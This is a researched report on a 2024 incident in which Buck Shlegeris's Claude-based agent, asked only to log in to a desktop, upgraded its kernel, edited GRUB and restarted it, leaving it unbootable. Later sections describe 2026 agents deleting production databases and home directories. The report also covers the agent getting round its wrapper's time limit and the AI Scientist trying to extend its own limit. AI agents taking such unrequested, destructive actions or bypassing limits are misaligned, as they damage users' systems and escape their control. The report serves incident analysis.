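# How Buck Shlegeris's Claude-based agent left his desktop computer unbootable in 2024

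## The agent, the two computers and the request

On 30 September 2024, Buck Shlegeris posted on X that an AI agent he built had left his desktop computer unable to start. He had asked it only to log in to the machine over his local network. The agent logged in and then, without being asked, upgraded the desktop's software and changed its startup settings.

Shlegeris is CEO of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to Redwood, he has worked there on empirical alignment (experiments on whether AI systems do what people intend) since mid-2021, and was previously at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

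The newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the post in full that October in *AI #84*. Shlegeris described his agent as "a wrapper around Claude", Anthropic's family of language models. The wrapper was ordinary code that let the model run commands and see their output in bash, a text interface for giving instructions to a Linux or Mac computer. Shlegeris wanted to reach his desktop but did not know its address on the network. He typed, "Can you ssh with the username buck to the computer on my network that ...". Then he walked away from his laptop and forgot about it.

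The laptop ran the wrapper, and the desktop was the computer the agent had to find. Claude ran on neither, since Anthropic's models run in data centres and exchange text with users over the internet. Claude could act on the laptop only by writing a command for the wrapper to run, and it could reach the desktop only through the laptop.

### The loop

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops. Shlegeris calls the code around the model a "wrapper", and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls it "scaffolding". That paper proposes a framework for tracing the causes of accidents involving agents, and cites this one as an example.

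1. The wrapper sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions that the wrapper's author writes in advance), the user's request and a note of what the model can do, in this case run bash commands.
2. The model replies with text, which may include a command.
3. If it does, the wrapper runs the command, collects the output and adds both to the running record.
4. The wrapper sends the whole record back to the model, which either proposes another command or writes a reply without one. A reply without a command ends the run.

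Anthropic describes the same cycle in the documentation for its current agent software, using the example of a request to fix failing tests. In the first turn, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the two relevant files in the second turn, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and writes a closing message in the fourth, without running a command. A question about which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, while a large job can chain dozens of commands.

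Shlegeris's request sits near the short end of that range. A search of the network, a login and a message giving the desktop's address would have met it, but nothing in the loop makes the run end there. The wrapper executes the command that completes the request and the command that goes beyond it in the same way. It also returns the output of a successful login to the model like any other output, which implicitly prompts the model to continue. GitHub's documentation for its own coding agent describes the signal that the loop has ended as "a mechanical signal", separate from any judgement that the task is done. A second signal marks a finished task, but the model has to send it and sometimes doesn't. GitHub adds that its agent makes no hidden calls to the model to check for completion. The same model that picks the commands therefore also determines whether the job is finished, and in a bare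 loop it indicates this only by ceasing to issue commands.

A wrapper can also include other limits. Anthropic's software accepts a maximum number of turns, a spending limit and rules about which commands need a person's approval. Without limits, Anthropic notes, the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own. The company considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but says the loop is more likely to run long on open-ended ones, such as improving a codebase. Shlegeris's request was very well scoped, but the run still went long. Whatever other limits his wrapper had, it did not require a person to approve each command, since the commands kept running while he was out of the room.

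The record also grows, because everything the model writes and every line that comes back stays in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. One command with long output can add thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's software replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and the company warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. A home-made wrapper handles a long record however its author programmed it to, and the author may not have programmed it to handle one at all.

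### Logging in without a password

SSH is a protocol for logging in to another computer and running commands on it. The other computer runs a server program that waits for connections. The user gives a username and an address, and once the server has checked that the user is allowed in, the user's commands run on that computer and their output comes back. A program can also use SSH. The wrapper on the laptop only needs to run `ssh` with the desktop's address and the command to run there, so the agent can work on the desktop without having its own software installed on it.

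The agent needed the desktop's address. A home router assigns local addresses to the devices on its network, and few people memorize them. A scanning program can try all of the couple of hundred addresses on a typical home network and list those that respond on SSH's default port. If only one machine responds, it is the one "open to SSH".

A password would ordinarily be the next obstacle, and SSH keys remove it. They come in pairs. According to the community guide for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, the private key sits on the computer that the user logs in from and the public key on the computer that the user logs in to. At login the first machine uses the private key to sign a piece of data, and the second checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network and nobody types anything. (An owner can protect the private key with a passphrase, but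 a helper program often keeps the key unlocked after its first use.)

Security guides recommend keys because they are far harder to guess than passwords. But the desktop checks only for possession of the key, which doesn't distinguish between the laptop's owner and a program running under the owner's account. An agent that can run commands as the user can therefore log in to any computer that accepts the user's keys. Shlegeris was away when his agent got in, so it probably used a key that was already in place.

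### Root rights

Logging in as "buck" is not enough to change the system, because Linux prevents ordinary accounts from altering operating system files. That takes root rights, the powers of the administrator account. Ubuntu users usually get these rights for one command at a time by putting `sudo` in front of it. By default `sudo` requires the user's password, though an owner can turn this requirement off.

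Ubuntu's guide *OpenSSH server* shows the sort of work this involves. It recommends using `sudo` to copy the SSH server's original settings file and protect the copy against changes before editing the settings. It also advises particular care with a remote server, because a wrong line can stop the SSH service from starting, which may leave the administrator unable to log in and correct it.

The agent must have had root access, although Shlegeris did not mention it in the post. He wrote that the agent upgraded the Linux kernel and edited the configuration of GRUB, the program that starts first on many Linux machines, and both require root on a normally configured system. Either the account "buck" could use `sudo` without a password or the agent could supply one.

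None of this was necessary for the request, which an account with no special privileges could have met. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the conditions that can lead to an incident, and give extensive privileges on the user's machine as their example. They are mainly concerned there that attackers might exploit the extra access. Shlegeris's case involved no attacker, but the agent itself could use the extra access while carrying out an ordinary request.

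### How a Linux machine starts, and how it fails to

When someone presses the power button, firmware on the motherboard checks the hardware and looks for a boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. On Ubuntu, this is usually GRUB. GRUB reads a configuration file that lists the available kernels and the options for each, shows a menu (unless the owner has set the waiting time to zero) and copies two things into memory. The first is the kernel, the core of the operating system. The second is the initramfs, a bundle of initial files containing the drivers and scripts that the kernel needs before it can read the main disk, including those that unlock an encrypted disk. The kernel uses these files to find the main disk, then starts the first regular program, which starts everything else, including the network, the login screen and the SSH server.

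The SSH server starts late in this sequence. If a machine gets stuck before that point, neither an agent nor a person can reach it over the network, and someone has to work on it in person.

Ubuntu and related systems get updates through apt, a tool that downloads and installs software packages. An upgrade can be slow because a machine that has gone months without one may need hundreds of packages, and because apt waits if another process, such as the automatic updater, is already installing something. The simplest kind of wrapper returns a command's output only once the command has finished, so the model has no output to distinguish a slow upgrade from a stuck one.

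In a normal kernel update, apt installs the new kernel alongside the old one. Scripts that come with the package then build a matching initramfs and rewrite GRUB's configuration, so nobody has to edit GRUB's files by hand. The newest kernel becomes the default, and the old one stays on the menu as a fallback. The system keeps running the old kernel until it restarts, so checking the running version right after a successful update still returns the old number.

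Several things can go wrong. The new kernel may not work on the machine. In *Ubuntu kernel upgrade borked my machine*, Holmes describes how his computer, running Ubuntu 21.10, would not get past the step that decrypts the boot drive one morning. It took him an hour and a half to work out that the kernel installed the day before was the cause. An apparent firmware bug had also prevented him from starting the machine from a USB stick. He eventually reached the GRUB menu and started the old kernel, which worked. He then raised the menu's waiting time from zero to five seconds so that he could reach it more easily. By his own log, the problem took him two hours, even though he had root rights, years-old fallback mechanisms and a working old kernel.

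An update can also stop halfway if someone kills apt or the partition that holds the kernels fills up. The disk may then have a new kernel but a missing or truncated initramfs. In that case, GRUB loads the kernel, but the kernel cannot find the main disk and the boot fails.

A mistake in a hand edit may also be the cause. GRUB's configuration has to identify the kernel file and the main disk correctly. If the file name is wrong, GRUB cannot load the kernel, and if the disk is wrong, the kernel starts but cannot find the rest of the system. On Ubuntu, the settings file people normally edit is not the one GRUB reads at start-up. A separate command generates the file GRUB reads from the edited one, so a mistake can have no effect until somebody runs that command and restarts.

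Shlegeris reported that "the computer no longer boots". Any of these problems would have that result, so we can't tell from his statement alone which one occurred. His statement also doesn't mean that he lost any data. A computer in this state usually has its files intact, and the owner can often repair it from GRUB's menu or from a system on a USB stick.

### Agent tools in September 2024

In the autumn of 2024, anyone with access to a capable model could build an agent like this one, because a loop that sends text to a model and runs the commands it returns takes a few dozen lines of code. Anthropic did not yet offer a finished product of this kind.

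Anthropic took its first step in that direction three weeks after the post. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), dated 22 October, announced a public test of a feature that let developers have Claude look at a screen, move a cursor and type. Anthropic called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, against 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. Models were better at working in text. The same announcement reported that the outgoing version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the new version scored 49.0%. Shlegeris's agent worked entirely in text, but he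 named its model only as "Claude", so these scores may not apply to it.

Developers who tried the October feature still had to choose which computer it would control. As Willison (2024) wrote in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* on the day of the launch, "you provide the computer". OpenAI's Code Interpreter, by contrast, ran a model's code on machines that OpenAI hosted, where a mistake could not reach the user's own system. Shlegeris had given his agent a laptop that could connect to his desktop.

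Anthropic launched Claude Code, its agent for programmers and the closest official counterpart to what Shlegeris had built, as a research preview on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). It became generally available with the Claude 4 models, which launched on 22 May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Live blog*), nearly eight months after the desktop failed to start. In September 2024, therefore, whoever wrote an agent's wrapper set the rules for what it could run unsupervised. thezvi introduced Shlegeris's post as "the current status of AI agents", in a newsletter section on things language models were not yet useful for.

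## What the agent did, from the request to the failed restart

Shlegeris's post linked to a log of the run, but thezvi's reprint has only the words "[logs here]" in place of the link and does not include the log. This account is based on the post and on what others have quoted from the log.

The wording of the post is not in doubt, because Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* carries a second copy that matches the first from the request to the final "no longer boots". It omits only the last remark, in which Shlegeris called the episode "probably the most annoying thing" to result from his being "wildly reckless" with an agent. A newsletter by the grugq (2024), dated 1 October, embedded the original post, which confirms the date and the request, but the embedded text cuts off before describing what the agent did.

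The post describes the whole run in one long sentence. It includes no commands, and the only timing it gives is the ten minutes that Shlegeris was away. He wrote that the agent "decided" to continue and "got impatient", which is his interpretation of what he found on his screen. A log would contain the commands, their output and perhaps some of the model's text. Ezell and colleagues count activity logs among the records that investigators need to find the cause of an incident, and they note that public incident databases usually leave out an agent's written reasoning. The commands would show several things that the post leaves unclear, including which line of the GRUB configuration changed and who restarted the desktop.

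### From the request to the login

Shlegeris asked the agent to log in as "buck" to whichever computer on the network was open to SSH. He then walked away and, by his own account, "promptly forgot" that he had started the agent.

Neowin gets this starting point wrong. It says that Shlegeris first asked the agent to do routine tasks, including updating some software and configuring security settings, and that the agent then went on to updates he had not intended. But the post that Neowin quotes further down the same page contains only one request, which doesn't mention updates or security settings. The mistake may come from the tool's usual work, since Neowin describes it as a Python program that Shlegeris used for small administrative tasks. The difference matters because Neowin's version implies that the agent took an authorised job too far, as it would have if it had been allowed to update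 some packages and had also updated the kernel, when Shlegeris had not asked it to update anything.

The agent "found the box", in Shlegeris's words, and logged in. He didn't describe the search, but scanning a home network usually takes a minute or two at most, so the agent probably spent most of the ten minutes on what came next.

By logging in to the desktop, the agent had done literally what Shlegeris typed and had also given him what he wanted, a way into a computer whose address he didn't know. A login command has to identify the computer, normally by its address, so the address was very likely already in the record on his laptop. The agent only had to send a closing message telling him so.

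### The steps nobody asked for

The agent first "looked around at the system info". Commands that do this show details such as the operating system version, the hardware and the free disk space, and they change nothing. On a generous reading, this step could count as part of the request, because the agent had just guessed which machine its user meant and had some reason to check its guess.

Shlegeris wrote that the agent "decided to upgrade a bunch of stuff including the linux kernel", the first step in his post that altered the desktop. He didn't report whether the agent chose the kernel specifically or upgraded everything. A general upgrade is at least as likely, since on Ubuntu it normally installs the newest kernel along with the other packages. (Shlegeris doesn't name the desktop's version of Linux, but his mention of apt points to Ubuntu or a close relative.) If the agent ran a general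 upgrade, one short, routine command would have installed the new kernel.

Shlegeris wrote that the agent "got impatient with apt and so investigated why it was taking so long". If apt was still running then, the wrapper must have returned control to the model before the upgrade finished, perhaps because it stopped waiting for a command after a set time or because the agent had started the upgrade in the background. Killing apt could have left packages half installed, but nothing in the post suggests that the agent did this. Shlegeris mentioned only an investigation and wrote that the update "eventually" succeeded.

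After the update, in the post's words, "the machine doesn't have the new kernel". This is the most puzzling step in the run, and the phrase fits at least three situations:

- The agent checked the running version before any restart and got the old number. This is normal, and the remedy is to restart the machine and leave GRUB alone.
- The agent had already restarted the desktop once and it had come back on the old kernel. A change to GRUB's settings would then be a reasonable thing to try.
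- The new kernel's files were missing or incomplete in spite of apt's success. An edit to GRUB could not supply them, and an entry pointing to them would fail.

The post mentions no earlier restart, which is weak evidence against the second possibility. In the first and third, the agent responded to a problem it had misread or not solved by changing a program that the desktop could not start without.

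The agent edited the GRUB configuration, but Decrypt altered Shlegeris's quotation in a way that makes him the one who edited it. The last known change before the failure therefore looks like a human's mistake. Both full copies of his text read "so edited my grub config", with no pronoun. The missing subject is the agent, whose actions the sentence has been listing since the login. His next sentence, about letting "it" continue, also makes little sense if he had taken over the keyboard himself.

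### Ten minutes in

When Shlegeris came back to his laptop after ten minutes, the agent had certainly found the desktop and logged in. The plainest reading of his post is that it had also done everything else up to the GRUB edit, because he lists all of it as what he came back to see. But ten minutes is rather short for a slow upgrade with an investigation in the middle, so he may have come back partway through and watched the later steps happen.

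Directly after describing the GRUB edit, Shlegeris wrote, "At this point I was amused enough to just let it continue." So the agent had already finished the upgrade and changed the boot configuration when he decided not to intervene. The desktop failed to start some time later, and the post doesn't describe what else, if anything, the agent did in between.

thezvi commented that Shlegeris had invited the trouble and "essentially chose to let this happen". Neowin made a milder version of the same point, that the outcome was not entirely the AI's fault. For the last part of the run this is fair. Shlegeris knew more about the risks than nearly any other user would, he could see that the agent had gone well past his request, and he let it go on because it was funny. It is less fair as a description of the upgrade. He had chosen to run an agent that needed no approval for its commands, and he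 called that reckless himself, but he didn't know that an upgrade was under way and had no chance to refuse it.

His choice may have ruled out an easy repair. If he had stopped the agent before the desktop restarted, the GRUB edit would have remained, but the old kernel would still have been running. He could then have logged in from the laptop, compared the file with a backup or with GRUB's defaults, and corrected it in a few minutes.

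### The restart and the apology

The desktop was then restarted. Neowin mentions a restart after the updates but doesn't say who started it, and the post goes straight from the decision to the result. The agent is more likely to have done it, because it had root access and restarting is the normal next step to get a new kernel running. Shlegeris could also have done it himself to see what would happen.

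The desktop did not start up again. The obvious possible cause is the GRUB edit, which was the last change Shlegeris reported and directly affects startup. Neowin treats the edit as the cause, but the post does not, and a faulty kernel installation earlier in the run would have looked the same from the laptop.

The agent kept running after the desktop failed because its wrapper ran on the laptop. According to quotations from the log, it ended with an apology that it could not fix the problem remotely. It had no way to do so, since it could reach the desktop only through SSH and the desktop's SSH server was no longer starting. The apology also means that the model had received information about the failure, either from connection attempts that got no reply or from something Shlegeris typed.

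### How lasting the damage was

Some of the coverage called the desktop "bricked", a word that normally describes a device its owner can't revive by ordinary means, often because its firmware is damaged. Nothing in the post indicates that this happened to the desktop. The changes Shlegeris listed were to software and settings on its disk, and a person sitting at the machine can usually replace those.

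How much work this takes depends on how far the computer gets in starting up. If GRUB's menu still appears, the owner may be able to choose an older kernel, as Holmes did. Dell's *Log in Problems after Running Updates in the Ubuntu Operating System* describes another method for computers that have problems after an update. The customer restarts, presses Esc when the Dell logo disappears (this can take several attempts), chooses recovery mode from the menu, opens a root command line and removes the most recent updates. Dell adds that an update that went wrong during installation may work the second time.

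Sometimes the boot menu doesn't help. In *nvidia dkms update renders laptop unbootable*, hjk321 (2025) described an Arch Linux laptop that crashed and restarted during an update. Several files needed for booting were missing, including the initramfs, and GRUB offered only the firmware settings. "What's the point of a fallback kernel if you can't get to it?" hjk321 asked. But the owner already knew how to fix it, by starting the laptop from a USB stick with a complete Linux system and repairing the installation on the disk from there.

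A post by mrenner (2026) on a forum for KDE, a Linux desktop, shows why this tends to work. The computer would not start, and its disk was encrypted, which adds a step to any rescue. But mrenner could still open the disk from a rescue system and concluded that "nothing is actually broken" except GRUB. Someone in that position can copy their personal files off the disk before trying anything else.

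Repairing GRUB is routine enough to serve as a training exercise. *SETA* (2026), a paper on building practice tasks for agents that work through a text terminal, includes one in which a failed update has corrupted a Linux server's GRUB configuration. The agent gets the damaged file, an incomplete settings file and a backup containing hints. It has to write a menu with entries for a normal start, a recovery mode and a maintenance mode, and the result must pass a program that checks GRUB files for errors. The kernel is a dummy, so the machine never has to start from the repaired menu. That makes the exercise easier than a real repair in one respect, because this kind of program checks syntax, and a menu entry with valid syntax can still name a disk that doesn't exist. The agent in the exercise can also access the damaged files throughout. Shlegeris's agent lost access to the desktop's files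 at the restart, and only someone with a keyboard and screen attached to the machine could regain it.

These examples involve other people's computers, so they show only what is usually possible. Shlegeris wrote that his own desktop "no longer boots", which describes its condition on the day he posted. Ezell and colleagues call it "unusable", which is accurate for a computer that nobody has repaired yet. Neowin wrote in its headline that the PC "could never reboot" from the updates, which presents one failed start as permanent. The strongest word Shlegeris used for the result was "annoying", and he did not say in the post whether he had tried to repair the machine or had lost any files.

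## Why the agent kept going: the reactions and explanations

Shlegeris said he had been "wildly reckless" with his agent, but that does not explain why the model went on to upgrade a computer he had only asked it to log in to. Journalists, newsletter writers and forum readers, many of them working from short summaries, proposed explanations in October 2024. Readers can check most of these explanations against the log, *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024), which Shlegeris published under his GitHub username.

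thezvi, who thought Shlegeris had asked for trouble, added that "proactive messing with things" to reach a goal was the default behaviour of such agents, and that they were still quite bad at it. This describes the search for the desktop well. Four ways of scanning the network failed or timed out before a fifth found the machine. It describes the upgrade less well, because by then the agent had reached the goal and no update could bring it any closer.

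Decrypt compared the episode with one involving the AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research that the Japanese company Sakana AI had announced that August. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the AI Scientist tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Shlegeris's agent also tried to get around a time limit. His wrapper cut off any command after 15 seconds, and when this stopped the upgrade, the agent first tried to allow it ten minutes and then started it again in the background, where the limit did not apply. But the system prompt called for commands that finish and return control, so running a slow job in the background was close to what the prompt recommended. Shlegeris's agent had also moved on to a new task, while the AI Scientist was still working on its assigned one.

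### Rogue or overeager

Neowin called the agent a "Rogue AI" in its headline. The technology news site Slashdot ran a similar headline, *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*. One Slashdot reader objected that technical people would take this to mean the agent had hacked its way to higher privileges. The reader said the agent had "promoted itself" only in the sense that someone who starts picking up litter along the highway has joined the city's waste department.

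The reader is right about the facts. The agent didn't have to bypass any security controls to start the upgrade, because the desktop accepted a key already on the laptop and `sudo` worked without a password. The agent first used `sudo` about half a minute after logging in, to read the last ten lines of the system log.

Using granted powers for a purpose nobody requested is still a failure. Shlegeris had given the account root rights for his own use, and on this occasion he wanted only a login. Anthropic has since used "overeager" for incidents in which its model was "taking initiative in a way the user didn't intend", a description that can apply even when no privileges were stolen. It fits this case better than "rogue", which suggests a breach or a hostile aim. The comparison to volunteers picking up litter is too kind, though, because the agent left the computer unbootable.

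### The instruction to continue

Another Slashdot reader, under the heading "It was a setup", wondered why Shlegeris had been surprised. The reader quoted two instructions from the system prompt, both of which appear in the log. The first was to "just continue rather than asking the user something" if the model could go on without help, and the second was "you don't need to ask before installing software".

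The line about software gives permission and doesn't set a task, though it looks like the more damning one. It most naturally applies when the agent needs a program that is missing, and the agent had begun its search by checking that the laptop had a scanning tool. It is a stretch to apply the line to replacing 268 packages on another computer. The prompt also included a rather garbled instruction to wait for the user when going ahead was "at risk of causing inconvenience".

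The agent considered whether a full upgrade would inconvenience anyone, but not whether anyone wanted it. It wrote that the upgrade could take a while and might require a restart, then checked how busy the desktop was and whether anyone was logged in. It found the desktop idle and concluded, "It seems safe to proceed with the upgrade."

A less noticed instruction probably mattered more. The prompt said "Always include a bash command in your message", unless the agent had to wait for the user. Only a reply without a command ended the run, so this instruction discouraged the agent from stopping. Four times during the upgrade, it wrote what reads like a closing message, advising Shlegeris to let the upgrade finish and offering further help. Each time it also included a command he could run later, in the same tags that marked commands for the wrapper. The wrapper ran the command immediately and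 sent back the result, and the model continued.

The last of these four messages included a suggested command for restarting the desktop, with the warning "only run this command after you're certain the upgrade has completed". The desktop refused the agent's next connection attempt, then stopped responding for a while. The wrapper had almost certainly run the restart command, which was intended as advice for later.

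The same instruction may explain what Shlegeris called impatience, because an agent that must send a command will tend to find one even when it has nothing to do. In the roughly five minutes between putting the upgrade in the background and the restart, the agent issued about forty commands, nearly all of them to check progress. It repeatedly wrote that it would wait and then checked again within seconds.

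Two other lines could have started the drift. One was an instruction to consider testing whether it had succeeded, once it thought it had finished. The agent's first command after the login asked for the desktop's name and operating system, a fair test of whether it had reached the right machine. The other was a note that Shlegeris's remote machines had Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated packages. The agent soon checked whether the desktop had Docker too, and ran Docker's test program. It then moved on to memory, running processes, system messages and updates, so a login check turned into a general inspection and then into maintenance.

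Such wording also appears outside home-made tools. *Proceed Without Asking* (Milco, 2026) reported a similar passage in Claude Code's system prompt, though the passage covered only reversible actions that follow from the original request.

### The notice about updates

The reader who called the episode a setup also pointed to Ubuntu's login message. It included the line "227 updates can be applied immediately", identified 179 of them as standard security updates, and gave the commands for listing them and checking for new ones. A model looking for something to do next could have interpreted this as a task.

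There is decent evidence for this. To look for updates, the agent combined the two commands that the message had suggested. But it had run nine other checks first, and it introduced the update check as the next in the series, without mentioning the message. An agent inspecting a neglected Ubuntu machine might well look for updates anyway, and these are the standard commands for doing so. The agent said it was upgrading because its own check had returned a long list of packages. It started the upgrade about a minute after logging in.

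A joke on Slashdot, that the agent was "just emulating a typical Linux user", suggests another possible explanation. Language models learn from text that includes guides in which administrators update a machine as soon as they log in. A model could have picked up that habit without the login message or the system prompt. One run isn't enough to separate these influences. Someone would have to repeat it many times with and without the login message, and then do the same with the lines of the system prompt.

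Shlegeris's request didn't contain the word "secure", which rules out one reader's suggestion that the word had confused the agent because securing a computer often involves installing patches.

### The context-window guess

A Slashdot reader proposed that the agent had lost its instructions because the request to log in had dropped out of the context window. The reader suspected that Shlegeris's wrapper did nothing to prevent this.

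The log's length is strong evidence against the explanation that earlier text had dropped out of the agent's context window. The whole log has about 184,000 characters, and the decision to upgrade comes roughly 53,000 characters in. Anthropic's main models at the time had context windows of 200,000 tokens, and a token usually covers several characters, so the entire run would have fitted. A home-made wrapper could have discarded text well before the window was full, but the agent began its unrequested checks directly after the login, in the first tenth of the log, when there was little to discard.

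A weaker version of this explanation is harder to rule out. By the time of the upgrade, the model's context window held a few lines of request and many pages of package names, and a model can give little weight to text that is still in its window. That might help explain why the agent stayed with the upgrade for so long, but it can't explain why the agent didn't stop once it had logged in.

### Blame, and the suspicion of a stunt

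Many readers blamed Shlegeris. One argued that anybody competent enough to write the script and set up SSH keys should have known not to give that access to software he didn't control, and compared this to the lessons in every company's compulsory security training. Another replied that studying AI risks was Shlegeris's job.

Two details in the log strengthen the case against Shlegeris. His system prompt also included instructions for reaching two other machines. The agent first logged in to one of those, and Shlegeris had to type a correction saying that he meant a machine on his local network, an exchange he left out of his post. He had therefore watched the agent misunderstand him once before he walked away.

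Shlegeris's answer on access was that an actual assistant must be able to modify the host system. As a general point this is hard to dispute, because an agent that can't change anything can't install a program or repair a setting. It is no defence of root access for a simple login. His difficulty was that he used one tool for every job, so even the smallest job ran with the powers that the largest might need. (Ways of narrowing those powers belong with the later incidents.)

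The criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent kept going. The agent could do what it did because it had root access, and nobody interrupted it because Shlegeris was away. But a person with the same access and the same request would have reported the address and stopped.

Some readers suspected that Shlegeris had staged the episode. One wrote that he was lying, another bet on an elaborate prank, and people elsewhere said it was for publicity. A milder suggestion was that the whole thing was an experiment. None of them offered evidence. The reader who suspected a prank argued that even an AI would not scour a network for SSH servers or get impatient with apt, but the log contains ordinary commands that correspond to both.

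The rest of the file also looks like a real run. The times reported by the laptop and the desktop agree, and the agent makes dull mistakes that few people would bother to invent, such as a badly formed time limit and two copies of the same monitoring script. The wrapper's code was in a folder labelled June 2024, which suggests that Shlegeris had not written it for the occasion. He most likely made an ordinary request and, once he saw what the agent was doing, let it continue out of curiosity. Still, a text file alone can't rule out fabrication, and Shlegeris, as the head of an AI safety organisation, has some interest in a story like this one.

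### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues mention the episode only briefly and don't analyse it. Their framework borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where a crash usually has a chain of causes. It distinguishes three kinds:

- **System factors** are built into the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use: the task, the tools and the information available.
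- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In their account, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most direct cause of the harm. The sorting that follows is the author's own.

The instructions to continue and to include a command are system factors. So are any habits the model picked up in training, though the log contains little evidence about those. It contains more about the wrapper, including three faults that the published explanations mostly missed. First, the wrapper seems to have run only the last command when a message contained several. The message about restarting had two commands. The first would have displayed the upgrade's progress so that Shlegeris could see when it had finished, but the wrapper apparently skipped it and ran only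 the restart. In two other messages with several commands, only the last one's output appears. Second, the 15-second limit closed the laptop's connection but left the upgrade running on the desktop. Third, the model seems to have mistaken the wrapper's output for messages from a person, since it wrote "Thank you for running the scan" when the user may well have been in another room.

Root access and the login message are contextual factors. The access is a clear case of what Ezell and colleagues call excessive tool access. The login message fits less well, because they list information that is inaccessible, unclear, of low quality or insecure, and this message was accurate, came from Ubuntu and was only irrelevant to the request. None of the three categories for agents clearly covers Shlegeris's absence, although the aviation scheme that the paper takes as a model has a level for unsafe supervision.

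Choosing to upgrade was a decision-making error, and the forgotten request would have been an observation error if it had been real. The log also contains errors of understanding. After the first time-out, the agent concluded that the upgrade had been interrupted and started a second one, but its list of running processes soon showed both upgrades. After the restart, it said the system had completed the upgrade, but the login message above its reply still showed the old kernel's version number.

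That version number helps answer a question on which Slashdot's readers disagreed. One of them, with 16 years of Linux experience, had never heard of a successful kernel upgrade that left a machine without the new kernel. Another answered that partly failed upgrades do this. The last package records before the restart list follow-up work for the new kernel as still pending. On Ubuntu, this work builds the kernel's start-up files and adds the kernel to GRUB's menu. The restart probably interrupted it. The desktop came back on the old kernel after this first restart, which Shlegeris's post doesn't mention. If the work was interrupted, the later GRUB edit was an attempt to repair something the agent's own run had broken.

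Few incident reports contain enough detail to work this out, because the public databases rely on news coverage and voluntary submissions, as Ezell and colleagues note. An investigator with only a database entry based on Neowin's coverage would have started with the wrong account of the agent's task. The paper's own case study shows the usual lack of detail. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The public notices left out so much that Ezell and colleagues could say only that Copilot "may have" failed to recognise the hidden instructions, or may have recognised them and complied anyway.

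They therefore advise developers to keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers. Developers would keep these records for a set period by default, and for longer if an investigation needs them. They note that Anthropic ordinarily stores inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies. Public reports could contain redacted versions, with fuller ones reserved for investigators. Shlegeris did roughly this when he blacked out machine names and keys and published the rest. This was easier for him than for a company because he was the developer, the user and the injured party, and had no customer's privacy to protect.

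The paper also calls for the exact model version and its settings, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Shlegeris didn't give the version in his post, and the log opens with the wrapper's filename but not the model's name. Without that information, nobody else can rerun the request under the same conditions to test whether the agent would have stopped at the login if the system prompt had allowed it.

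## What later incidents and studies say about limiting agents

Cases from 2026 suggest that the episode was not just a quirk of Shlegeris's home-made tool, whose system prompt discouraged the agent from stopping. These cases involved newer models in finished commercial products. In one, the agent completed its task correctly and then started another that nobody had requested.

### PocketOS and GPT-5.6 Sol

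On 24 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running in the programming tool Cursor, was working on a routine task for PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system kept for testing, when it hit a credential problem. Founder Jer Crane, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It could do this because it had found an API token, a credential that programs use in place of a password, with far wider powers than the task needed. Crane (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with its volume-level backups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Claude-Powered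 AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* that the disruption lasted over 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on 9 July 2026, and complaints about deleted files followed within days. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three. Joey Kudish, a developer, said the model finished his task and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. A subagent (a helper started by the main agent) received a wrong or incomplete path and deleted files from his home directory, but he restored them from backups. Bruno Lemos, another developer, said the model emptied the tables of a live database by running destructive tests on it. Matt Shumer, an investor, lost nearly all the files on his Mac during what the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes as a cleanup task. He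 had been using full-access mode, which lets the agent work directly on the computer. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said such deletions most commonly happened in that mode, with no automated review and no sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files a program can reach). He called them an "honest mistake", in which the model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory instead.

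Kudish's case is the closest to Shlegeris's, because both agents had done what they were asked before they began the harmful work. The PocketOS agent was still trying to finish its task when it did the damage. Shumer had apparently wanted a cleanup, so his loss came more from a badly executed command than from overreach. Like Shlegeris's agent, the PocketOS and Shumer agents had much more access than their jobs required, and no person had to approve the commands that did the damage.

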